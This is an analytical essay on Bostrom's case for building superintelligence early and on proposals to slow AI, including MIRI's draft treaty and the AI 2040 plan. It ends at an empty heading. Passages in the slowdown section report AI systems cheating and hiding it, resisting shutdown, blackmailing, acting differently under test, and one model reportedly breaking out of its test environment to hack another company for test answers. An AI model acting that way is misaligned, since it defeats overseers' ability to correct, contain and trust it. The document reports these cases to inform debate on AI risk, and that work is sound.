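# Bostrom's Argument That Machine Intelligence Could Reduce Overall Risk, and Whether Slowing Its Development Would Help

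## The question and the concepts it needs

Superintelligence is a machine intelligence that would greatly outperform the best human minds in nearly every field. It does not exist yet, and many people who study it fear it could kill everyone. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, estimates a roughly 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death.

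The same technology might also remove many other causes of death. A superintelligence that worked as its makers hoped could speed up medical progress, help states avoid wars and find defences against engineered diseases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this possibility in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) to argue for building superintelligence early, though with great care. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he starts from the premise that waiting without superintelligence is also dangerous. Some 170,000 people die every day, and humanity as a whole faces a continuing risk of catastrophe, which Bostrom expects to grow as other powerful technologies appear.

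Critics of AI development have likened it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The patient must decide whether to have the operation, and when. Without surgery the chance of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation could kill the patient at once or bring many years of better health, and a more skilful surgeon may become available if the patient waits. The comparison fits individuals better than the species, because humanity won't necessarily die out, whereas everyone now alive will die of something.

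The question became practical in 2026. That September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Within days, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described the industry as divided over the idea.

### The basic terms

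Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence covers scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and leaves open what a superintelligence is made of. It excludes Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, because it could only play chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community. They achieve things no single person could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence similarly, as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

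Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. The boundary between AGI and superintelligence is a matter of taste, and Bostrom does not draw one in his 2026 paper because his models don't depend on it.

An AI is aligned if its goals and conduct are what its makers intended and are also good for people. Both conditions are necessary. OpenAI describes alignment as making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight", but a superintelligence that faithfully served a small clique could fit that description. Bostrom listed this case in 2003 among the ways developing superintelligence could go wrong, along with the better-known case of a well-meaning team that makes a mistake in the machine's goals.

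An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. The second part of the definition includes outcomes that people would survive. One of Bostrom's examples is a false utopia, a world that looks desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

### Risks that accumulate and risks taken once

A state risk is one that people face for as long as some condition lasts. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* uses the example of asteroids. If nobody can deflect them, a large impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. The risk of nuclear war accumulates over time in the same way.

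A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another. The standard example is the creation of the first superintelligence. The danger begins with the transition, so waiting longer beforehand does not add to it. Bostrom introduced the terms "state risk" and "step risk" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk".

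The distinction matters because haste affects the two kinds of risk differently. A state risk always gives some reason to leave the dangerous state sooner, but a step risk gives no such general reason to hurry. Delaying the step helps if people use the time to make it safer, has no effect if they do not, and does harm if the conditions for taking it get worse.

Calculating a state risk over many years requires its hazard rate, the chance per year that the bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate stays at *h*, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90.5%, so the risk over the century is about 9.5%.

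| Hazard rate | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 50 years | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% a year | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% a year | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

For small risks and short periods, multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years is close enough. It is inaccurate at the bottom right of the table, where it would give 100%. The table also assumes, for simplicity, that the hazard stays the same from year to year.

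The calculation can also give an annual risk from a cumulative one. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, guesses that without AI there is a more than 50% chance of civilisation ending or badly decaying within a hundred years. A constant risk of about 0.7% a year would produce a 50% chance over that period. His figure includes social collapse as well as extinction, so it cannot be compared directly with an estimate of extinction alone.

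Background risk is the total risk people face each year before anyone launches a superintelligence. Its size depends on what one counts. Bostrom (2026) counts the deaths of individuals from every cause, including old age. He assumes the average person has 40 years left, which gives a hazard of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. Counting only existential catastrophes gives a much smaller number.

The launch is the moment when someone deploys superintelligence at scale. Bostrom concedes that this would probably be a drawn-out process, but a single date makes the trade-off easier to see. The catastrophe probability is the chance that a launch at a given date kills everyone. The rate of safety progress is the fraction by which the catastrophe probability falls with each year of waiting. At a rate of 10%, a probability of 20% would fall to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two.

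### Two different claims about total risk

People who discuss this subject often conflate two claims. The first is that superintelligence would lower the total risk to humanity if it went well, and the second is that building it sooner would lower that risk.

The claim about a good outcome leaves little to dispute, because most of it follows from the definitions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an aligned superintelligence would not itself be a threat and would be capable enough to deal with the threats that remained. One may doubt that it could deal with all of them. Because the claim is conditional, it gives no indication of how likely the good outcome is.

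Suppose the background risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year, launching superintelligence today would have a 10% chance of causing one, and a successful launch would end the background risk. Launching today then carries a total risk of 10%. Waiting ten years adds about 1% of background risk. If safety work in those years lowers the launch risk to 8%, waiting reduces the total to 8.9%. If the work lowers the launch risk only to 9.5%, waiting raises the total to 10.4%. The break-even launch risk is about 9.1%. Superintelligence removes the other risks in all of these cases if it goes well, so that claim cannot determine when to build it. The timing depends on whether the danger of the launch falls faster than the other dangers accumulate, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reaches the same rule.

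Never launching is another option, and whether it is safer depends on the time horizon. On the same figures, the risk without superintelligence is 9.5% over one century, slightly less than the risk of launching today, and 18.1% over two. If the hazard never fell, permanent abstention would eventually be riskier than any launch that wasn't certain to be fatal, though that is a strong assumption about the next few hundred years.

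Many people accept the claim about a good outcome but reject the one about haste. Alexander puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, well below his figure for a future without AI. He does not conclude that anyone should speed up, because short, well-chosen pauses might improve the odds a great deal with little sacrifice. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, grants that delay postpones real benefits for people alive today and for the security of civilisation, but thinks a wiser world would still restrain development quite a lot. Even the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would hold superintelligence back only until people can develop it safely.

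### What "slowing" can mean

Two people who both favour slowing AI may want quite different things.

One option is to slow research without stopping it. Goertzel (2026), who attacks Amodei's September essay in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, reports that the essay asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that progress on the scale of 2025's should take five to ten years. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* suggests that governments could try to slow progress with a tax on the computing power companies use for research, rising with the amount used, and a hard limit on that amount. A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that a slowdown and a pause would have much the same effect, and that a pause is simpler to enforce.

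A cap on capability allows development to continue below a set limit. In practice the limit is usually an amount of computing power, which inspectors can measure more easily than capability. Participants in a 2023 debate that Alexander summarises broadly took a pause to mean that governments would ban models trained with more computing power than, for example, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and would either regulate smaller ones or leave them alone. Such a cap becomes less effective over time, because training methods improve and the same computing power produces a more capable model each year.

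Delay can also come after a system is built but before it is deployed. Bostrom divides the time to launch into two parts: the time until AGI is technically ready, and any further wait that people choose before deploying it. Researchers would spend the second part studying the actual system instead of guessing at it from its predecessors. A plan can be fast in one part and slow in the other, so it makes little sense to ask whether its author is for or against speed.

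A pause is a temporary stop, by one developer or by many, to training or deploying more capable AI. The 2023 open letter that made the idea famous asked for six months. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was far narrower. The company halted one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. A pause may also end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. A common worry about pauses is overhang, where computing power or know-how builds up unused during the pause and allows a sudden jump once it ends.

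An indefinite ban has no planned end. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a worldwide prohibition in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom nevertheless reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett sees a considerable chance that a pause would become an indefinite ban in practice, even if its advocates intended it to be brief.

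Real proposals mix these forms. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its authors offer as a recommendation, has the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the two countries first stop training new models, then resume under mutual inspection while alignment research continues. Even this delayed path is not slow by ordinary standards. By the mid-2030s of the scenario, only 8% of Americans are in paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with one of the authors.

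It also matters who slows down. A single company can slow down alone if it has a lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach the front-runner's present capability. Slowing everyone takes regulation or a treaty. Some people would rather change the order in which technologies arrive than the overall pace, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the protective ones. This policy is called differential technological development.

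### Whose risk, and where the positions part

The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, while the impersonal view also counts the good of possible future people. The choice between them changes what "risk" covers, since a death from old age matters a great deal on the first view but very little compared with extinction on the second.

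There are four positions on how fast to develop machine intelligence. In 2003, Bostrom argued for building superintelligence carefully and as early as possible, so that it arrives before other dangerous technologies. Advocates of slowing down want developers to hold back until they know how to make it safe. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom leaned towards reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Others want faster progress in general, or at least in the technologies that protect people. These positions differ on whose interests count, how large the other risks are, whether extra time makes AI safer, and what happens when some developers slow down and their competitors do not.

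## Bostrom's argument from the order in which technologies arrive

The oldest of the four positions comes from one paragraph at the end of Bostrom's six-page paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper is mainly about what goals designers should give a superintelligence, and only the last section discusses whether they should hurry or delay building one. Bostrom answers by comparing superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, which he also considered dangerous. Advanced nanotechnology is machinery that could build weapons and much else atom by atom.

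### The argument of 2003

Bostrom starts from the claim that if superintelligence is feasible, people will probably build it sooner or later. Declining to build it today therefore only postpones the risk of building it.

He then claims that a superintelligence could help people reduce or eliminate other existential risks. His example is the risk that people will use nanotechnology in war or terrorism. Elsewhere in the paper, he lists technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop, including weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power.

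The argument also depends on the premise that nanotechnology would not offer similar protection against superintelligence. Bostrom does not state this premise in the 2003 paper, but he had already made the point in a 2002 paper, which he cites for it in his 2014 book.

If all this is right, people face fewer dangers if superintelligence arrives before nanotechnology. They must still survive the arrival of superintelligence, but if that goes well, the superintelligence can deal with nanotechnology. In the reverse order, they face the dangers of nanotechnology and then, if they survive, those of superintelligence as well. Bostrom concludes that "implementing superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible" seems to minimize overall risk.

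Most of the paper is about what that care would involve. Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence might have no rival and might be able to defeat any attempt to change its top goal, so its designers must get that goal right at the start. He doesn't say how much delay this would justify. But developers who don't yet know how to give a machine the right goal cannot meet the condition, so they cannot cite the argument as a reason to launch.

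Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, once reasoned in much the same way. In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that "Friendly AI", his term for AI that reliably benefits people, would help considerably in dealing with nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnology would not help people deal with AI, and even expected it to do some harm, since it could provide enormous computing power that made AI easier to build but no easier to make safe. However, he wanted Friendly AI specifically to come first, and an unfriendly AI would be no use against nanotechnology.

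### The two-technology calculation

Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and the other technology has a 10% chance. Suppose also that a successful superintelligence removes the other danger completely. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%. If the other technology comes first, people must survive both, and the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.

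If people use the wait to make superintelligence safer and its risk falls to 10%, the total risk with the other technology first is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and waiting is slightly safer. The two orders are equally risky if the wait lowers the superintelligence risk to about 11%.

In general, let *s* be the risk from superintelligence today, *n* the risk from the other technology, and *s′* the risk from superintelligence after the wait. Waiting is safer when *s′* is less than (*s* − *n*) / (1 − *n*). The table applies this condition with *s* = 20%.

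| Risk from the other technology | Total if it comes first and the wait brings no safety | Waiting is safer if the superintelligence risk falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| 5% | 24.0% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 28.0% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 36.0% | no level is low enough |

The last row shows that if the other technology is at least as dangerous as superintelligence is today, no amount of safety work during the wait can make up for facing that technology without superintelligence's help.

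The opposite case is more favourable to waiting. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe and the other technology still has a 10% chance, waiting breaks even when it lowers the superintelligence risk to about 44%. That is a reduction of one ninth, whereas a superintelligence risk of 20% had to be reduced by almost half. If waiting doesn't make superintelligence any safer, developing superintelligence first is always the safer order, but the advantage can be slight. With a 90% superintelligence risk, the total risk is 90% if superintelligence comes first and 91% if it comes second.

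### What Bostrom changed in 2014

Bostrom returned to the question in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, with a fuller account of the dangers a superintelligence could reduce. He mostly took the impersonal view and so judged policies by their effect on existential risk. He argued that a superintelligence would almost eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, or at least prevent them from killing everyone, for example by settling people beyond Earth. That gain is small because the natural risks are small. In a 2006 talk, printed as *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he had pointed out that natural risks had not wiped out humanity in the past 100,000 years and so would probably not do so in the next hundred.

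The larger gain would come from reducing dangers that people create. Besides nanotechnology, Bostrom lists synthetic biology, climate engineering and tools of social control that could support a tyranny. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes with such technologies than people do and be better at recognising when to take precautions. It might also form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could end the risks that come from failures to cooperate, such as wars and technology races.

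Bostrom also qualified the advice to build superintelligence as soon as possible. If natural risks and others unrelated to new technology are small, the exact date matters little on the impersonal view, as long as superintelligence arrives before the other dangerous technologies. Speeding it up therefore helps only if that changes the order. *Differential technological development*, a 2015 post by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives an example. If advanced AI would arrive in 2050 anyway and atomically precise manufacturing in 2060, bringing AI forward would not reduce the risks from the manufacturing. AI has advanced much faster than this kind of nanotechnology since 2003, so Bostrom's original example now gives little reason to hurry. Someone making the argument today would need a different example, such as engineered diseases.

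The most important change concerns the assumption that creating superintelligence is equally risky whenever it happens. Bostrom pointed out that the case for "sooner is better" depends on this assumption. If the risk falls with time, delay may be better, even though it gives other catastrophes more time to occur. He considered this especially plausible if superintelligence is much more dangerous than the other technologies, and the calculation above supports this view.

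He expected the risk to fall significantly over several decades, mainly because researchers would have longer to work on the control problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence does what its makers want. They had only recently recognised the problem, and most of the best ideas were no more than about ten years old. If it proved very hard, progress might continue for a century. Bostrom called the extra time a very strong consideration against extremely early arrival.

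He also hoped civilisation would improve, with less violence, more international cooperation and better judgement about risk. He was less sure of this, since it depends on how optimistic one is about present trends. Better surveillance and lie detection, for instance, could help governments stop terrorists but could also make a tyranny permanent.

Bostrom weighed these benefits against the risk of waiting, which he thought was low. If technology stood still at its 2014 level, he thought an existential catastrophe within ten years was very unlikely. A decade's delay would therefore add only a little state risk and might considerably reduce later step risks.

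Bostrom also noted that a hypothetical "universal accelerator", which sped up everything by the same factor, would not change the outcome. He thought the control problem depends more on foresight and theory than on accumulated experience, so the number of years before superintelligence might matter less than how far work on control has progressed by then and how capable the people in charge are. By the same reasoning, slowing safety research as much as AI would not make the launch of superintelligence safer.

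### Why he thought faster computers were probably bad

Bostrom applied this reasoning to computer hardware and concluded that faster progress was probably undesirable on the impersonal view, because faster computers would bring machine intelligence sooner and leave less time to solve the control problem.

Faster computers could also make machine intelligence more dangerous when it arrives. With enough computing power, developers can rely on brute-force methods and need less understanding of what they are building. A large stock of fast computers also makes a sudden jump to superintelligence more likely, because the first program good enough to improve itself would have ample hardware to run on. People would then have less time to respond and less chance of containing the system by limiting its access to computers. Cheap computing power would also help small projects catch up with large ones.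 *Superintelligence 27*, a March 2015 discussion post for an online reading group on the book, summarises the concern that small projects are less likely to care about safety.

Bostrom also saw advantages. A sudden jump makes a singleton more likely, which could prevent conflict afterwards. Cheap computers had also made the internet possible, and the internet had helped research on the control problem, but he thought existing hardware was already good enough for most benefits of that sort. He called his conclusion tentative and said it could be wrong if the other existential risks were extremely large.

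In the same chapter, Bostrom says that the person-affecting view favours speed, since almost everyone alive today will otherwise be dead within a century. His 2003 argument does not depend on this, or on the value of a future that delay would postpone, which he discussed in another 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". He meant to return to the impersonal question in his 2026 paper, but analysed only the interests of existing people.

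### How well the premises hold

The claim that people will build superintelligence sooner or later is an instance of what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture holds that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom accepts that research and development might stop, particularly if there is a catastrophe. Gaining a capability can also take a very long time. People were apparently flying paper lanterns before AD 200, but nobody went up in a hot-air balloon until 1783.

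The argument can still hold if there is some doubt on this point. With the original figures and no safety gain from waiting, the total risk with the other technology first is 10% + 18% × *q*, where *q* is the chance that people who survive that technology ever build superintelligence. This total equals 20% when *q* is about 56%. People should therefore still prefer superintelligence first if they think *q* is higher than that, but not if they believe a permanent ban has a good chance of holding.

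However, Bostrom would consider some worlds without superintelligence unsafe. In the 2006 talk, he listed a world government or social order that stopped technological progress among the existential risks, because humanity would never reach its potential. That judgement depends on one's values, and a ban on superintelligence alone would let most other technology advance.

The claim that a superintelligence could remove other risks is more doubtful than the calculation makes it look. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to develop mature nanotechnology quickly, so if superintelligence came first, people would still have to manage nanotechnology, but they would have a superintelligence to help them.

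Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) write in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that superintelligence could lead to the discovery of a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once someone has invented it. Preventing its spread could require extreme forms of surveillance and global agreement. Superintelligence would bring this danger whether or not nanotechnology came first, so the danger is not a reason to build nanotechnology first. But it means that a well-behaved superintelligence might not be enough to keep people safe, especially if several rival states each had one. Open Philanthropy likewise suggests that advanced AI could greatly reduce the threat from biological weapons but leave nuclear weapons very destructive.

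Partial protection reduces the advantage of putting superintelligence first. If a successful superintelligence removes only half of the other technology's 10% risk, the total risk is 24% with superintelligence first and 28% with it second. If it removes none, the total is 28% in either order.

In a note to the 2014 book, Bostrom also acknowledged that the asymmetry between the technologies is debatable. Nanotechnology might be the easier challenge, and dealing with it first could force states to build better institutions and cooperate more, leaving them better prepared for superintelligence. On the figures used here, this preparation would have to cut the superintelligence risk from 20% to 11%, which is a lot to expect from institutions alone. Nanotechnology could also increase that risk by providing the powerful computers that worried Yudkowsky.

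Bostrom took the possibility more seriously for whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular human brain into software in enough detail for the copy to think. Emulations might help a great deal with the control problem. If the leading project were six months ahead of its rivals and its emulations ran at 100,000 times human speed, they could spend the equivalent of 50,000 years on the problem before any competing emulations existed. But the world would face two dangerous transitions instead of one, and Bostrom found it very unclear which order carried less total risk. Applying the 2003 argument to a technology that might arrive before superintelligence therefore requires showing that the technology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

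### A test with survey figures

An Open Philanthropy post applied the argument to estimates from a 2008 conference at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. The post spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe AI would end those other risks. If AI arrived a year sooner, it would then remove about 0.16 points of other risk. The lost year of preparation would cancel that benefit if it raised the risk from AI by about 3.3% of its original value, from 5% to about 5.16%.

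The post then supposes that 20 more years of research would halve the AI risk. Each lost year of research would add 0.125 points of risk on average, less than the 0.16 points avoided, so speeding up would be slightly safer.

The answer depends heavily on how dangerous AI is compared with all other risks combined. If they are equally dangerous, losing a year is harmful once it raises the AI risk by more than 1.2% of its value. If AI is ten times as dangerous, the threshold is 0.12%, and it is hard to believe that a year of safety research would reduce the risk by less than that. If AI is a tenth as dangerous, the threshold is almost 12%.

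The post draws no firm conclusion and expresses little confidence in the survey, whose respondents were probably more worried about catastrophe than most people. The assumption that risk is spread evenly is also unrealistic, since dangerous technologies will probably cause most of their risk after they arrive. Still, the exercise shows that someone could accept Bostrom's point about falling riskiness and still favour speed if they thought AI was one of the smaller dangers.

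### The Great Filter objection

In 2014, Bostrom's preference for delay relied on his view that the risks of waiting are low. In *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, recorded Kenzi Amodei's objection to this view. The objection starts from the absence of any sign of alien civilisations.

Astronomers can detect about 10<sup>22</sup> stars, yet nobody has seen evidence that a civilisation from any of them has spread through space. At least one step between the formation of a star and a visible, space-faring civilisation must therefore be extremely hard to pass, and this step is called the Great Filter. Humanity has already passed it if it lies in the past, perhaps at the origin of life. If it lies ahead, humanity will probably fail to pass it, as everyone else has.

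One approach to reasoning from our own existence implies that the filter probably lies ahead. If the early steps are easy, many civilisations reach our stage, so it is less surprising that we are at it.

Amodei then argues that a hostile superintelligence is unlikely to be the filter. A machine that killed its makers and then colonised space would be as visible as its makers would have been. If a successful superintelligence would also keep its makers fairly safe, the filter must act before a civilisation builds one. The risks that come before AI would then be larger than they look, and might include some that nobody has thought of. That would strengthen the case for reaching superintelligence early.

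Commenters on *Superintelligence 27* disputed several steps. One pointed out that an AI could destroy a civilisation without expanding into space. In that case the empty sky is no evidence against dangerous AI, and AI could be the filter. Another suggested that a friendly AI might not try to claim the universe, and that any probes it sent out might be hard to notice. Some civilisations could then have built superintelligence successfully without our knowing.

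Another reply was that the known risks, even taken together, do not look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, so the filter is more likely to be behind us. One participant thought the filter was the emergence of cellular life. The approach that places the filter ahead of us is also disputed. It depends on the self-indication assumption, according to which your existence makes it more likely that many observers exist. Bostrom had published an argument against that assumption in 2002.

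The objection is some reason to be less confident that the risks of waiting are low, but it only weakly supports hurrying. If something destroys practically every civilisation before it can build a superintelligence, it has presumably also destroyed those that hurried. And because the danger might be one that nobody has identified, we cannot tell from the argument whether arriving a few years earlier would avoid it.

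## The case for slowing down

Many people who want to slow AI down accept that a well-behaved superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers, but they doubt that developers can meet Bostrom's condition of building it with great care. They think that nobody yet knows how to be careful enough, and that companies racing each other will not wait until someone does.

Advocates of slowing down disagree about how much delay is necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide halt that could last for decades. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a plan in July 2026 in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by about ten years, while AI keeps improving until it matches the best human experts.

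### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how developers make modern AI systems. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until a system performs well. Programmers don't write the rules it follows, so Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". Nobody can look at the weights and tell what the system is aiming at, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Developers can only reward good behaviour and hope that it carries over to situations the training did not include.

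*Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists AI behavior that nobody has fully explained. A Microsoft chatbot threatened its users, some systems reportedly cheat and try to hide it, and others resist shutdown or resort to blackmail in experiments. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, describes a newer incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test.

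People survived these failures and can study them, which is how engineers usually learn. Early submarines often flooded or exploded, as *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* points out on the same website, and the accidents helped later designers build safer ones. A misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from the accident. It might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that does not require human survival.

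Testing weaker systems first helps less than one might expect. A system that detects that developers are testing it may behave well until it no longer needs to. The hardest problems may also be ones that appear only in systems already too powerful to stop.

Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason in principle why people couldn't build an aligned superintelligence with different methods and a much better understanding of what they were doing, but they consider current methods a dead end. They also reject the argument that researchers need more powerful systems to study, because they think existing ones could keep researchers busy for decades.

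The research leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively. The failures seen so far are good evidence that present training methods are unreliable, but much weaker evidence for a figure that high. The figure also depends on the failures persisting as systems become more capable and on developers not correcting them in time. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect.

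### The draft treaty

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They share the view that developers are not on course to solve alignment in time, but their case for a halt does not depend on the risk being as high as 90%. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry for risks hundreds of times less likely.

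Since a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, the halt has to be global. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Under the treaty, the two countries would lead a coalition to bring in the rest of the world, using sanctions if necessary.

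The treaty would limit the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. States would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough that it would have ruled out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would protect specialised applications such as self-driving cars.

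Limits on computing power are not enough on their own. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take less than 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, so anyone could train it without approval. A single discovery can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold. The treaty would therefore prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way to avoid it.

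To check compliance, the coalition would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Research is harder to monitor than chips, but only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. States would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. If a country openly built superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

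Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might not be enough. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so they want a treaty that can last for decades but that leaders can end early if the work goes well. They also expect governments to need years to deal with problems such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, even if researchers solve alignment quickly.

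Some people hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem and more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

They would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had several years of success and broadly agreed that their methods worked, and once a monitored international project was ready to proceed. They concede that the treaty could break down before then. Leaders might have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of dropping the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. They admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign, and that the treaty would be less effective if AI advanced much further first. They want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's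 median estimate for full automation was the end of 2028.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation from the AI Futures Project, written as a story. In it, the American government realises in the late 2020s that it is losing control of AI. It fears that slowing down alone would give China the lead, so it proposes a deal. The AI Futures Project also considered a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S, but preferred a plan it thought governments could keep to.

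Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Neither country trusts the other, so each must be able to see what the other's chips are doing. Few companies design or make advanced AI chips, and each is within reach of one government or the other. The two countries take joint control of the supply, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and move them to data centres the other side can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

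The main purpose of the deal is to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and progress becomes extremely fast. In the scenario, this leads to superintelligence in 2030 if there is no deal. With a deal, the two countries raise a shared limit on capability step by step. By the mid-2030s, AI systems match the best human experts, and the countries pause at that level.

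They spend the pause on alignment. At first they don't assume that the expert-level systems are trustworthy, so they keep them in secured data centres, have AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and hire people to look for ways the systems could escape. Researchers use these systems to develop more trustworthy ones, then use vast numbers of those to work on aligning a superintelligence. In the story they succeed by around 2040, but if they didn't, the pause could go on indefinitely.

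The plan allows much more AI progress than the treaty does. In the scenario, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments eventually cap growth at one doubling a year. A payment to every American citizen rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steep falls in prices. These forecasts are a weak part of the scenario, because they require AI and robots to spread through the economy far faster than earlier technologies did. Much slower growth would make the years of delay less prosperous but would not weaken the safety argument.

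Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting much longer than 2040. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could eventually reach an intelligence explosion, though it would need more than a decade. Better chips and methods would also let smaller and smaller groups train dangerous systems.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | States monitor all large groups of chips and ban large training runs | Computing power keeps growing in data centres that the rival country can inspect |
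| Research on more capable AI | States prohibit it | Companies publish it, and regulators ban the most dangerous methods |
| Best new AI during the delay | Limited by the ban on large training runs | As good as top human experts by the mid-2030s |
| Length of the delay | Possibly decades | About ten years, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |

Kokotajlo recommends the plan because he considers the alternatives worse, but he does not claim that it is safe. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it, and he and his colleagues gave 5–20% odds that governments would adopt anything like it. He now also thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules. Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones.

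### How delay is supposed to lower the risk

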